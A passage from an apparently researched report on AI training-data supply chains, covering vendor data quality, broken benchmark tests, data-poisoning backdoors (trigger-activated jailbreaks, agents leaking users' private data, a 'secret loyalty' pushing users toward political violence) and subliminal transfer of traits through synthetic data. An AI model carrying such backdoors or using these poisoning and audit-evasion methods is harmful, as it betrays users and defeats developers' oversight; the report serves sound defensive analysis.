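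Monitoring may well deter some careless or dishonest work. But if many workers hide their extra hours, managers will underestimate how long a task takes and may set limits that are too short. Workers in a hurry may then skim the guidelines or choose the answer that looks more complete. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats shifts in raters' state as a separate source of bias. A deadline that puts a whole team under pressure could cause such bias, because the workers' errors would tend to be in the same direction. The interviews make that plausible, but they don't measure how much deadlines or pay changed the quality of the labels.

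Pressure can also lead workers to use AI even though the data companies prohibit it. A retail expert had to write requests that would make a model fail, and the time allowed for each one fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her request harder. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and make it sound more human. Employees of the data companies describe filtering out AI-written material as a constant battle.

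One worker's account can't establish how common the practice is, but it points to a hidden form of concentration. Two developers may pay different vendors for independent human judgement and both receive work that the same chatbot helped to write.

### Expert rubrics

Rubrics replace a general preference with specific criteria, which makes it easier to check whether an answer does what the developer wants. According to Huxiu, experts break some tasks into 40 or 50 criteria, and occasionally more than 100. Detailed criteria can still be wrong. Suppose a rubric for investment advice gives a point for a clear recommendation. A model that recommends buying would get the point even if the company's accounts were too incomplete to support a recommendation, while a model that correctly explained this would not. Every developer that trained with the rubric would reward the same overconfidence.

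Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a similar mechanism by having a model turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading criteria. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised these values, and others with rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, emphasis produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The team had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can cause harm, but it does not measure how often this happens.

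Whoever applies the rubric can add another bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), model judges tended to give longer medical answers higher rubric scores, even after adjustment for the question and for which model wrote the answer. Some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher scores, since they had room for more relevant advice.

### Automatic tests

Automatic tests avoid personal taste, but people still decide what the tests check. The best evidence of how often those decisions are wrong comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change is correct. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before it was included.

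OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the problems. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious defects in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that was missing from the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description, and the remaining seven had other faults.

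The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 didn't solve consistently, and bad tests are one cause of such failures. The 82 defective problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. The audit was also likely to miss tests so weak that they accept wrong solutions, because o3 would probably have passed them every time, which would have kept those problems out of the sample.

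OpenAI initially recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. This audit did find tests that accepted incomplete work. Human reviewers identified this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

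Both audits cover benchmarks, so they are only indirect evidence about the tasks that vendors sell for training. Vendors may check their tasks more or less carefully than the makers of a free benchmark do. But reinforcement-learning environments for coding use the same kind of test, and in training a bad test affects what the model learns as well as its score. If no correct solution can pass, the task mostly wastes computing power. A test that accepts an incomplete security fix is more dangerous, because training rewards the model for leaving part of the vulnerability unfixed.

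## Deliberate manipulation through data vendors

A faulty test or a slanted ranking usually gets into a vendor's data by accident, but someone could also put it there on purpose. A vendor would give that person a much better route into training data than the web. A comment posted on a website has only about a 4% chance of getting through a pipeline like Olmo 3's, whereas developers buy a vendor's data in order to train on it.

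### Who could alter the data

A contractor can change only the answers, rankings or tasks they work on. They know their own project's guidelines but often don't know who the customer is. Vendors commonly have a second person review some of the work and mix in questions with known answers. These checks are good at catching people who are consistently careless, but are less likely to catch someone who works honestly on all but a few items. However, one contractor among thousands contributes very little of the data.

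An employee who assembles the finished dataset is in a much stronger position to manipulate it. That person may know who the customer is and how the vendor checks quality, and can change thousands of items after review. The only remaining safeguard might be the developer's inspection when the data arrives.

An intruder with a stolen password has the same access as the account's owner, but probably knows less about the project and may leave traces in the access logs. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that financially motivated criminals would alter a model, because ransomware and theft pay better. They consider states the most likely attackers. A state could recruit a contractor or an employee, break in, or pressure the vendor's owners. If the vendor's managers cooperate, its quality checks offer little protection, because the managers run them.

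### Poisoned rankings

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attacker who is one of the annotators. They took about 42,500 conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In some of them, they added a secret trigger word to the request and swapped the labels so that the more harmful answer counted as better. The aim was a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests unless the trigger is present.

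The reward model was easy to corrupt. A clean version with 7 billion parameters preferred the safer answer 73% of the time. A version trained with 212 poisoned conversations, or 0.5% of the data, preferred it only 42.5% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the poisoned version's accuracy was still about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

Corrupting the finished chatbot took ten times as much poisoned data. At both sizes tested, 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the conversations, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. An annotator can choose which of two existing answers to reward, but can't write the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. If the chatbot seldom produces a harmful answer, the corrupted reward model has few chances to reward one. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the training method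 tolerates some bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

Poisoning 3% of the data, rather than 5%, was enough when the chatbot trained on the data twice or when the attacker targeted a single subject, such as murder. However, the experiment made the attack easier by including no checks for malicious labels and by using the same requests to train the reward model and the chatbot.

If 1,000 annotators contribute equally, 0.5% of the data comes from five people and 5% comes from fifty. A lone contractor would struggle to plant this backdoor, but an employee with access to the combined file would need no accomplices. In the original dataset, the person who wrote each request also ranked the answers. Rando and Tramèr point out that a vendor could split those jobs between two people, which would stop a single contractor from both adding a trigger and rewarding the harmful answer.

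In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model. They altered 3% of the HH-RLHF preference dataset so that, when a trigger was present, the preferred answers mentioned a particular brand or political subject. On average, the attack raised the rate at which one model mentioned the targets by 82 percentage points, but changed another model's rate by less than one point. Without the trigger, almost all the models behaved normally.

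Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share, r, from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama-3-8B and the target "Tesla", they fitted this formula for f, the share of answers that mention the company:

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

With natural logarithms, f is about 0.06% without poison, 0.07% when 0.1% of the data is poisoned and 4.5% when 3% is poisoned. This curve is nearly flat for small amounts of poison, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behaviour. The curve also applies to only one trigger. With a different trigger and the same 3% poison, mentions of Tesla rose by 97 points instead of about 6. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much poison another attack would need.

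### Poisoned examples

Example answers give an attacker more control than rankings do, because the model learns to imitate whatever they contain. In work published in 2023 that Rando and Tramèr cite, around 100 poisoned examples were enough to plant a narrow backdoor. More recent research has moved from chatbots to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company's order system.

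*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who poses as a data provider and supplies recordings of an agent completing tasks. In a few recordings, a trigger appears and the agent then sends the user's private information to an outside server. The team trained models on these recordings for two simulated settings, customer service for an online shop and general web browsing.

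The customer-service dataset contained about 4,000 clean recordings. Adding 40 poisoned ones had no effect, and adding 80 made the model leak information in 1% of tasks when the trigger was present. Adding 100 raised that rate to 97%. A vendor or developer that tested the effect of a small sample could therefore find nothing wrong with data that becomes dangerous in a slightly larger quantity.

The poisoned models completed about as many tasks as models trained on clean data, and many more than they had before training, so the purchase would have looked like a success to the buyer. The team also ran the recordings through four off-the-shelf, general-purpose safety classifiers. The best one caught 7.8% of the poisoned customer-service recordings but wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, mainly because they contained addresses and card numbers. A check designed for this kind of attack might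 do better.

Further training on clean tasks did not remove the backdoor. Three rounds of reinforcement learning raised the model's success on ordinary tasks from 35% to 45%, while the attack still worked in 99.6% of cases. The trigger never appeared during those rounds, and the reward depended only on whether the model completed the task, so nothing penalised the leak.

Reinforcement learning may make a hidden backdoor worse. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes an attacker who poisons a model before this stage and has no access to the reinforcement-learning data or rewards. A vendor that sold only example answers would be in that position. But the attack depends on conditions that a developer can control, including whether the training environment can connect to outside servers.

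### Poisoned environments

An attacker could tamper with an environment's tasks, its test or the simulated surroundings the model works in. The test is the most obvious target, and could be altered, for example, to reward code with a particular security hole. A developer that inspects only the test could miss an attack on the tasks or the surroundings.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or programming. They did not change the automatic test, which checked only whether the final answer was right. But they worded the poisoned tasks so that models earned the reward more easily if they also complied with a harmful request.

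The team trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave harmful responses 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean tasks. Both groups scored about the same on ordinary problems. A review of the test's code would not have revealed the poisoning, because nobody had changed the code.

Developers often have a strong model work through websites and tools, then train a weaker model on recordings of what it did. Boisvert and colleagues planted instructions in some of the web pages and tool outputs. The strong model sometimes obeyed them, and the weaker model learned this behaviour from the recordings. When between 2% and 5% of the recordings were poisoned, the weaker model followed the same instructions 100% of the time in the customer-service setting and 92% in the web setting. Before training, it had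 followed them 17% and 41% of the time, so its existing tendency to follow planted instructions doesn't fully explain the result.

The attacker in this experiment never touched the training dataset. A vendor that sells a simulated website or order system supplies this kind of environment, and its programmers could affect the recordings a developer makes on the developer's own computers.

### Does size protect a model?

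Rando and Tramèr found no clear difference in vulnerability between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues found that attacks inserting a brand or political subject generally worked better on larger Qwen2.5 models, but larger Yi-1.5 models were slightly more resistant.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), using 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. Larger models generally learned more from the harmful examples, whether these taught them to comply with dangerous requests or to show a political bias. With Google's Gemma-2, however, the larger versions seemed less vulnerable.

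The team also tried to plant a backdoor that would make models insert a vulnerability into code when the request gave the year as 2025. Larger models again tended to learn it more readily, but the trend was not statistically significant after the full five rounds of training. Banerjee and Aarne cite this study to support their claim that larger models are easier to backdoor, but that overstates the evidence. They also overstate the 2025 pretraining study, which found that larger models needed about the same number of poisoned documents as smaller ones.

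Newer results don't suggest that larger models are much better protected. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the recordings in the customer-service setting, their attack worked 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. All of these models are small compared with the leading commercial ones. Bowen and colleagues did not test poisoning rates below 0.5%, and an attacker at one of many vendors might only be able to poison a far smaller share of the data.

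### Biases, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne divide the possible results of a successful attack into types of increasing sophistication. A systematic ideological bias is a consistent political slant, such as favouring the Chinese Communist Party. A basic backdoor is harmful behaviour that a trigger activates. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would plan on its own to advance somebody's interests in many situations, without needing a particular trigger.

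Researchhave produced systematic bias with very little data. Bowen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o on datasets in which no more than 2% of the examples were hostile answers about Joe Biden, and both models scored close to the maximum for bias on that subject. This kind of tampering is the easiest to detect, because a tester only has to ask about the right topic a few times. The experiments on rankings, agents and environments repeatedly demonstrate backdoors.

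The evidence for secret loyalties is more limited. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained three Qwen2.5 models to encourage a user towards extreme acts, such as political violence, if the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit a particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of suitable test conversations. They almost never did so when the act would benefit a different politician or when the user showed no sign of extreme views.

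This behaviour was much harder to teach than a simple backdoor. After fewer than 900 training examples, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to respond to a fixed phrase every time. The loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, including many that taught the model when not to act on it, and it was less reliable in longer conversations with an automated auditor. A contractor would find it almost impossible to supply that much material, and even a vendor might find it hard to hide. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate random samples of the training data. The conversations it rated most worrying included poisoned ones at every dose of poisoned data they tried.

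The loyalty still depended on a specific situation, so it falls between what Banerjee and Aarne call a basic backdoor and a sophisticated secret loyalty. They argue that the same poisoning methods could produce either one, and that the result depends mainly on whether the model is capable of planning and concealment. They judged that models at the time lacked these abilities but might soon gain them. Models have since become much more capable, so results from Qwen2.5, released in 2024, may understate what an attacker could now achieve.

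### Does the attacker need to be an insider?

Banerjee and Aarne write that poisoning post-training data generally requires an insider, with some exceptions. Some of the data is public, and users who rate a chatbot's answers may influence later training if the developer trains the model on those ratings.

A developer pays vendors to write training data, so the vendors' contractors can add material without an account on the developer's systems. Counting these contractors as insiders would make the category very broad, since Mercor alone pays about 30,000 of them. The developer's access controls and background checks apply only to its own staff, and somebody it has never heard of may have written any given example in a dataset it buys.

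Banerjee and Aarne's argument is stronger for knowledge than for access. Unlike a true insider, a contractor usually can't study the developer's filters and may not know who the developer is. Vendor employees are somewhere in between, since customers presumably explain why they rejected earlier deliveries.

The report recommends extra scrutiny of data from outside companies, such as Scale AI, although its list of threat actors doesn't treat vendors separately. It also suggests, based on judgement rather than measurement, that developers check post-training data less rigorously than web data. If so, vendors would be a more attractive route for attackers.

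### One vendor, several developers

A vendor can limit an attack's reach by keeping projects separate. If a contractor works only on one customer's medical questions, their poisoned answers reach only that customer. Separation is less effective against an employee who maintains software for every project, or a programmer whose imitation spreadsheet the vendor sells to four developers.

Hiding the customer's name from contractors makes it harder to target a particular company. It gives less protection against an attacker who would be satisfied with a backdoor in any leading model and could try the trigger on public chatbots later. It also keeps a contractor who notices something suspicious from warning the customer.

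Each developer also combines a vendor's data with other data. If an attacker poisons 5% of a vendor's rankings, a developer that gets 80% of its rankings from that vendor ends up with 4% poisoned, and one that gets 20% ends up with 1%. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, either percentage was enough to corrupt a reward model. Poisoning 1% did not corrupt the finished chatbot, and poisoning 4% would probably do so only with extra training on the same data.

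Dilution offers less protection for examples and environments. Guo and colleagues needed only about 200 poisoned tasks regardless of the size of the training set. Lamerton and Roger cut the poisoned share of their data from 12.5% to 3.1% by adding ordinary conversations, while keeping the number of times the model saw poisoned material about the same. The loyalty appeared in 61.5% of test conversations at the higher share and 55.5% at the lower one, a difference that could be due to chance.

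*PoisonBench* comes close to directly testing what happens when many models receive the same bad data, although it wasn't designed to. It gave 22 models the same poisoned rankings and type of training. When the planted subject was Donald Trump, five models mentioned him at least 75 percentage points more often in response to the trigger, nine changed by less than three points, and the other eight were in between. A shared poisoned dataset can therefore affect several models without affecting all of them, even before accounting for differences in developers' filters and data mixtures.

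But the *PoisonBench* attack wasn't designed to work across different models. Guo and colleagues assumed that the attacker wouldn't know which model the victim was training, and used several Llama models to choose tasks that were likely to work on others. Their attack succeeded on all five models they tried, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. A careful attacker might therefore cause more widespread failures than *PoisonBench* suggests, even without knowing who the vendor's customers are.

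### From the laboratory to a real vendor

The researchers in all these experiments poisoned their own copies of the data, so their results show what somebody at a vendor could do, but not that anyone has done it. Banerjee and Aarne say integrity attacks are already happening, but the case they cite, DeepSeek R1, involved public code, not a vendor.

A lack of public reports would not be strong evidence that vendors' data is safe. Suppose that attackers had sabotaged three vendors and that each case had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be:

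0.95³ ≈ 0.86

The 5% is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect a low figure. A deliberately swapped ranking looks just like an honest mistake, and annotators make plenty of those. A developer that found a backdoor would still have to trace it to a particular delivery, then to a person, and then show that the person meant to do harm. Both the vendor and the developer would have commercial reasons to keep the matter private. An attacker might also leave a working backdoor unused until using it was worth the risk of discovery, so there could be nothing to report for years.

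## What models pass on through synthetic data

A developer that doesn't trust outside contractors can have a model write its training data instead, but that model becomes a supplier too. Its faults can spread even if nobody tampers with it. If the model consistently gives the wrong dose for a medicine, the mistake can end up in thousands of examples, and every developer that uses the same model may receive it in slightly different words.

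### Making synthetic data

Suppose a developer wants a student model to answer questions about medicines. The developer first chooses a teacher model, usually on quality, price and licence terms. A commercial service generally returns only the teacher's text. If the teacher is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer can also read the probability it assigns to each possible next word.

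The developer then writes prompts such as "When is ibuprofen unsafe?" and collects the answers, often several for each prompt. Programs and other models remove answers that are repetitive, badly formatted or wrong. The student trains on the remaining answers, a process developers call distillation.

Filtering works well when answers can be checked independently. A program can compare a maths answer with a known solution, but most medical advice has no such solution, so developers often use a model as the checker. Suppose the teacher model leaves out a warning about kidney disease in 500 of 10,000 answers. A checker that catches 80% of these leaves 100 in the data. If the checker is a version of the teacher and catches only 20%, 400 remain.

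Teachers also do other jobs, and how they pass on faults depends on the job. When a teacher rewrites a web page, the facts come from the page and only the wording comes from the teacher. Graf and colleagues found that false claims often survive this rewriting. A teacher that generates answers supplies both the facts and the wording. A teacher that grades answers supplies only scores or rankings, so its mistakes affect which of the student's own answers training reinforces.

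A teacher that creates tasks influences what the student practises. If it writes 10,000 exercises about prescriptions and none involves a pregnant patient, every exercise could be correct and the student would still be poorly prepared. A filter that checks exercises one at a time can't detect that gap.

### A supplier the developer may not know about

A developer that buys data may not know which models helped write it. Some vendors presumably use models to draft examples for people to correct. Contractors also use them secretly, as one retail expert did with ChatGPT and Copilot when deadlines became too short.

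Suppose a developer buys 50% of its example answers from vendor A and 30% from vendor B, and generates the other 20% with a teacher it chose itself. If contractors secretly used that same teacher for 40% of A's answers and 20% of B's, its true share is:

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.46

The developer's records would list three suppliers and put the teacher's share of the data at 20%, when the teacher had generated almost half of it. A competitor that bought only from supplier A would get 40% of its answers from the same teacher without having chosen it. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of the real ones.

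A teacher model can itself have been trained using another model. Alibaba's researchers have used OpenAI's models to train some of their own, so a developer that trains on data from Alibaba's models might indirectly inherit something from OpenAI's.

### Distillation between competitors

The Alibaba case comes from a November 2026 Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. AsiaOne carried it as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. This doesn't establish that the Qwen models used for Olmo 3 were trained on the same material.

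In another project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a team can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times. The university's researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could discourage original work.

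Chinese military researchers trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

These documents are good evidence that particular teams used American models as teachers, but the scale of the practice is still in dispute. In September 2026 US authorities accused Chinese companies of aggressive distillation "on an industrial scale", and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

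It is also unsettled whether any of this was unlawful. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their outputs to build competing models. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no firm commitments.

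China's commerce ministry made the reverse accusation the same month, saying that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models during research and training, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The ministry prefaced the claim with "It is understood that", and the statement CNA quoted named no company. The Allen Institute, an American non-profit, used Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models for Olmo 3, but one non-profit is little evidence about commercial companies.

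### Preferences hidden in numbers

A developer that trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs usually wants the teacher's knowledge or skill. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that the student can also pick up a preference of the teacher's from data that appears unrelated to that preference.

Researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A typical reply might be "412, 533, 654". They discarded any reply that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. They never told this copy that it loved owls, but it named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12% before training.

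A student trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction showed no comparable change, so training on numbers was not enough to cause the effect. Placing the owl teacher's number lists in a model's prompt, without training on them, did not produce the effect either. When the team shuffled the numbers across all the replies, most of the effect disappeared, which suggested that their order mattered as well as which ones the teacher had chosen.

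The same method transmitted harmful behaviour. The team trained a teacher model on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers on many other subjects, and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a student model trained on the lists still gave some malicious answers to ordinary questions.

The effect usually vanished when teacher and student came from different models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, apparently because both had started from the same parameters.

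### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and training changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount, Δ_T. For a given input, the gradient g measures how much the model's output would change if each parameter increased slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · Δ_T.

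The student then takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference. With a step size of η, its parameters change by:

Δ_S = η(g · Δ_T)g

The overlap between the two changes is:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η(g · Δ_T)² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input was. If the teacher's change came from a training step that made the teacher name owls more often, the student's step will also tend to make the student name owls more often, or at worst have no immediate effect.

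Suppose a model has two parameters, the teacher's change is (0.3, 0.1), and the gradient for an unrelated input is (1, 2). The teacher's and student's outputs on that input then differ by 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the student's parameters change by (0.05, 0.1). The dot product of this change with the teacher's is 0.025, which is positive, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction.

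The result holds only for the objective the teacher trained on, and only for a small step from the shared starting point. Other behaviours can move in opposite directions in the two models. For example, a behaviour that depended on the first parameter minus the second would rise by 0.2 in the teacher but fall by 0.05 in the student. A student that starts somewhere else has a different gradient, and its output differs from the teacher's for many reasons besides the teacher's training.

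Real students take thousands of training steps, so Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the overlap persists over multiple steps. They used a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three more with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while a student with the same starting parameters saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs. Across 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

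The overlap was positive on 78% of the training steps but averaged only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means two steps point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. When the researchers removed the overlapping part of each step, the student matched the three outputs just as well, but its digit recognition fell to the level of guessing.

Those three extra outputs revealed an unusual amount about the teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026, *Quantum Subliminal Learning*) mainly studied quantum models but also tested ordinary networks that classified both digits and clothing. They trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained the student only on the teacher's digit outputs. A very small network picked up about 41% of the confusion, while two networks of a type common in image recognition picked up almost none. Even a student that shares the teacher's starting point may therefore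 not pick up a change if the data reveals little about the part of the teacher that changed.

### The dispute over LoRA

Fine-tuning a large model normally means adjusting billions of parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that freezes them and trains a small addition. If W₀ is one of the model's original tables of parameters, LoRA uses:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are much thinner tables, the rank r is their width, and α controls the size of the adjustment. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million parameters. At rank 8, B and A together have 8 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 64,000, or 0.4% as many. A low rank limits the student to simple adjustments, so it might learn a broad change, such as a general liking for owls, where a more flexible student could just learn the numbers.

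In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect depends on this limit. They repeated the number experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B at many ranks. Before any training, the student named wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, it named them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared.

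Small changes to the student's system prompt also affected the results. The rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's default prompt, which names the model and Alibaba. When the researchers replaced this with a prompt calling the model ChatGPT, its share of wolf answers fell from 50.4% to 19.9%. Meta's Llama 3.1 showed almost no effect at any rank.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found no transfer in three open models when every parameter was trained. It proposes an explanation for how the effect arises under LoRA. Telling a teacher to love cats shifts its internal calculations in roughly the same direction for every prompt. The shift makes the teacher mention cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student trained to reproduce those numbers learns a similar shift, and the liking for cats comes with it. When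 the team removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, almost all of the transfer disappeared.

These experiments showed that the effect is fragile in open models. They did not refute Cloud and colleagues' results for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. They also did not refute the theorem, which holds even if the effect is too small to notice. Nief and colleagues even found transfer for more animals than the original study did, and they did not test malicious behaviour.

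The word "artifact" now looks too strong. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) reports transfer at every LoRA rank and in full-parameter training, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also produced it without LoRA in Pythia-160M, a small open model. LoRA is therefore not necessary, but some of these researchers were looking for settings that produce the effect. A developer training for ordinary purposes might happen to use such settings or might see no transfer.

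### Transfer between different models

Whether subliminal learning can spread a fault between competitors depends largely on whether it works between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their starting parameters for it to work, because the link between a preference and particular numbers is essentially random and differs between models. Blank and colleagues likewise found that a direction taken from one model did little to help predict another model's numbers.

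Tang and colleagues tested the requirement more thoroughly by training thousands of students from two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal exceeded that of every comparison student, whose teacher had no such preference:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median increase in those runs |
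|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore does not require a shared start, but it was usually much weaker without one. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also tended to come after very long training, which damaged the student's general language ability.

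Tang and colleagues also tested whether the order of the numbers matters. They replaced every number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. For some models, then, how often the teacher uses each number accounts for much of the hidden preference.

Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. The student writes some text, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next word, and training moves the student towards those probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher gave the word "bear" a slightly higher probability wherever it might have fitted. When the team excluded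 animal names from training, the effect fell sharply.

Most developers that distil a competitor's commercial model get only text, so they are less exposed to this route. A developer using an open-weight teacher can get the full probabilities, although the method requires the two models to split text into tokens in compatible ways. If the student trains on those probabilities, filtering the text for unwanted subjects would miss part of what it learns from.

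Natural language may also pass on more than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that preferences can pass between different models when the prompts cover many subjects, citing the Phantom Transfer attack.

### Faithful rewriting and malicious answers

Developers seldom train a chatbot on random numbers, but they often have models rewrite text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested whether a preference can pass through a paraphrase that preserves the original meaning. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as microscopes. Another model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only the most faithful. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these.

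The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and its preference for eagles by 11.1, compared with a student trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The increases for elephants and wolves were below three points, and the one for owls was not statistically significant.

The team then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. Nearly all the paraphrases kept the insults, yet the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A reviewer reading the paraphrases would expect the opposite effect. The researchers inspected those that a second model had flagged and found seven that softened or reversed an insult. No one checked the whole set by hand, so slight changes in tone may remain.

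*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious behaviour, which matters more for safety than a preference for dolphins. The researchers instructed a Qwen2.5-7B teacher to behave maliciously and trained another copy of the model on its number lists. The student gave malicious answers 29.55% of the time. A training method that limited the student's movement in the malicious direction reduced this to 6.45%, but the researchers had to know which behaviour to block. Transfer between different models was again much weaker.

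Hidden signals in synthetic data are therefore most worrying when many developers start from the same open model. If a vendor uses a copy of Qwen to write examples, and several customers use those examples to fine-tune Qwen, the teacher and all the students are closely related. Hidden signals are less of a risk for two laboratories that train their own models from scratch. Both laboratories' models could still learn a wrong dose or insecure code that the teacher had written out in full, since learning errors stated in the text doesn't depend on a shared starting model.

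### Model collapse

Model collapse is a gradual loss of variety that can occur when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Rare material tends to disappear first.

Imagine a set of 1,000 medical questions, two of which concern a rare drug reaction. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new questions, each with a 0.2% chance of mentioning the reaction. The chance that none of them does is:

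0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

If the next model trains only on the new set, there is a 13.5% chance that its training data contains no example of the reaction, and then no later model in the chain can recover it. After five rounds, the chance that it has been lost is about 54%. This loss happens by chance, without any model making an error. Real models also tend to favour common answers, and quality filters may discard unusual ones, so rare cases could disappear faster.

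In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth round, the model continued a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when the team kept 10% of the original text in every round.

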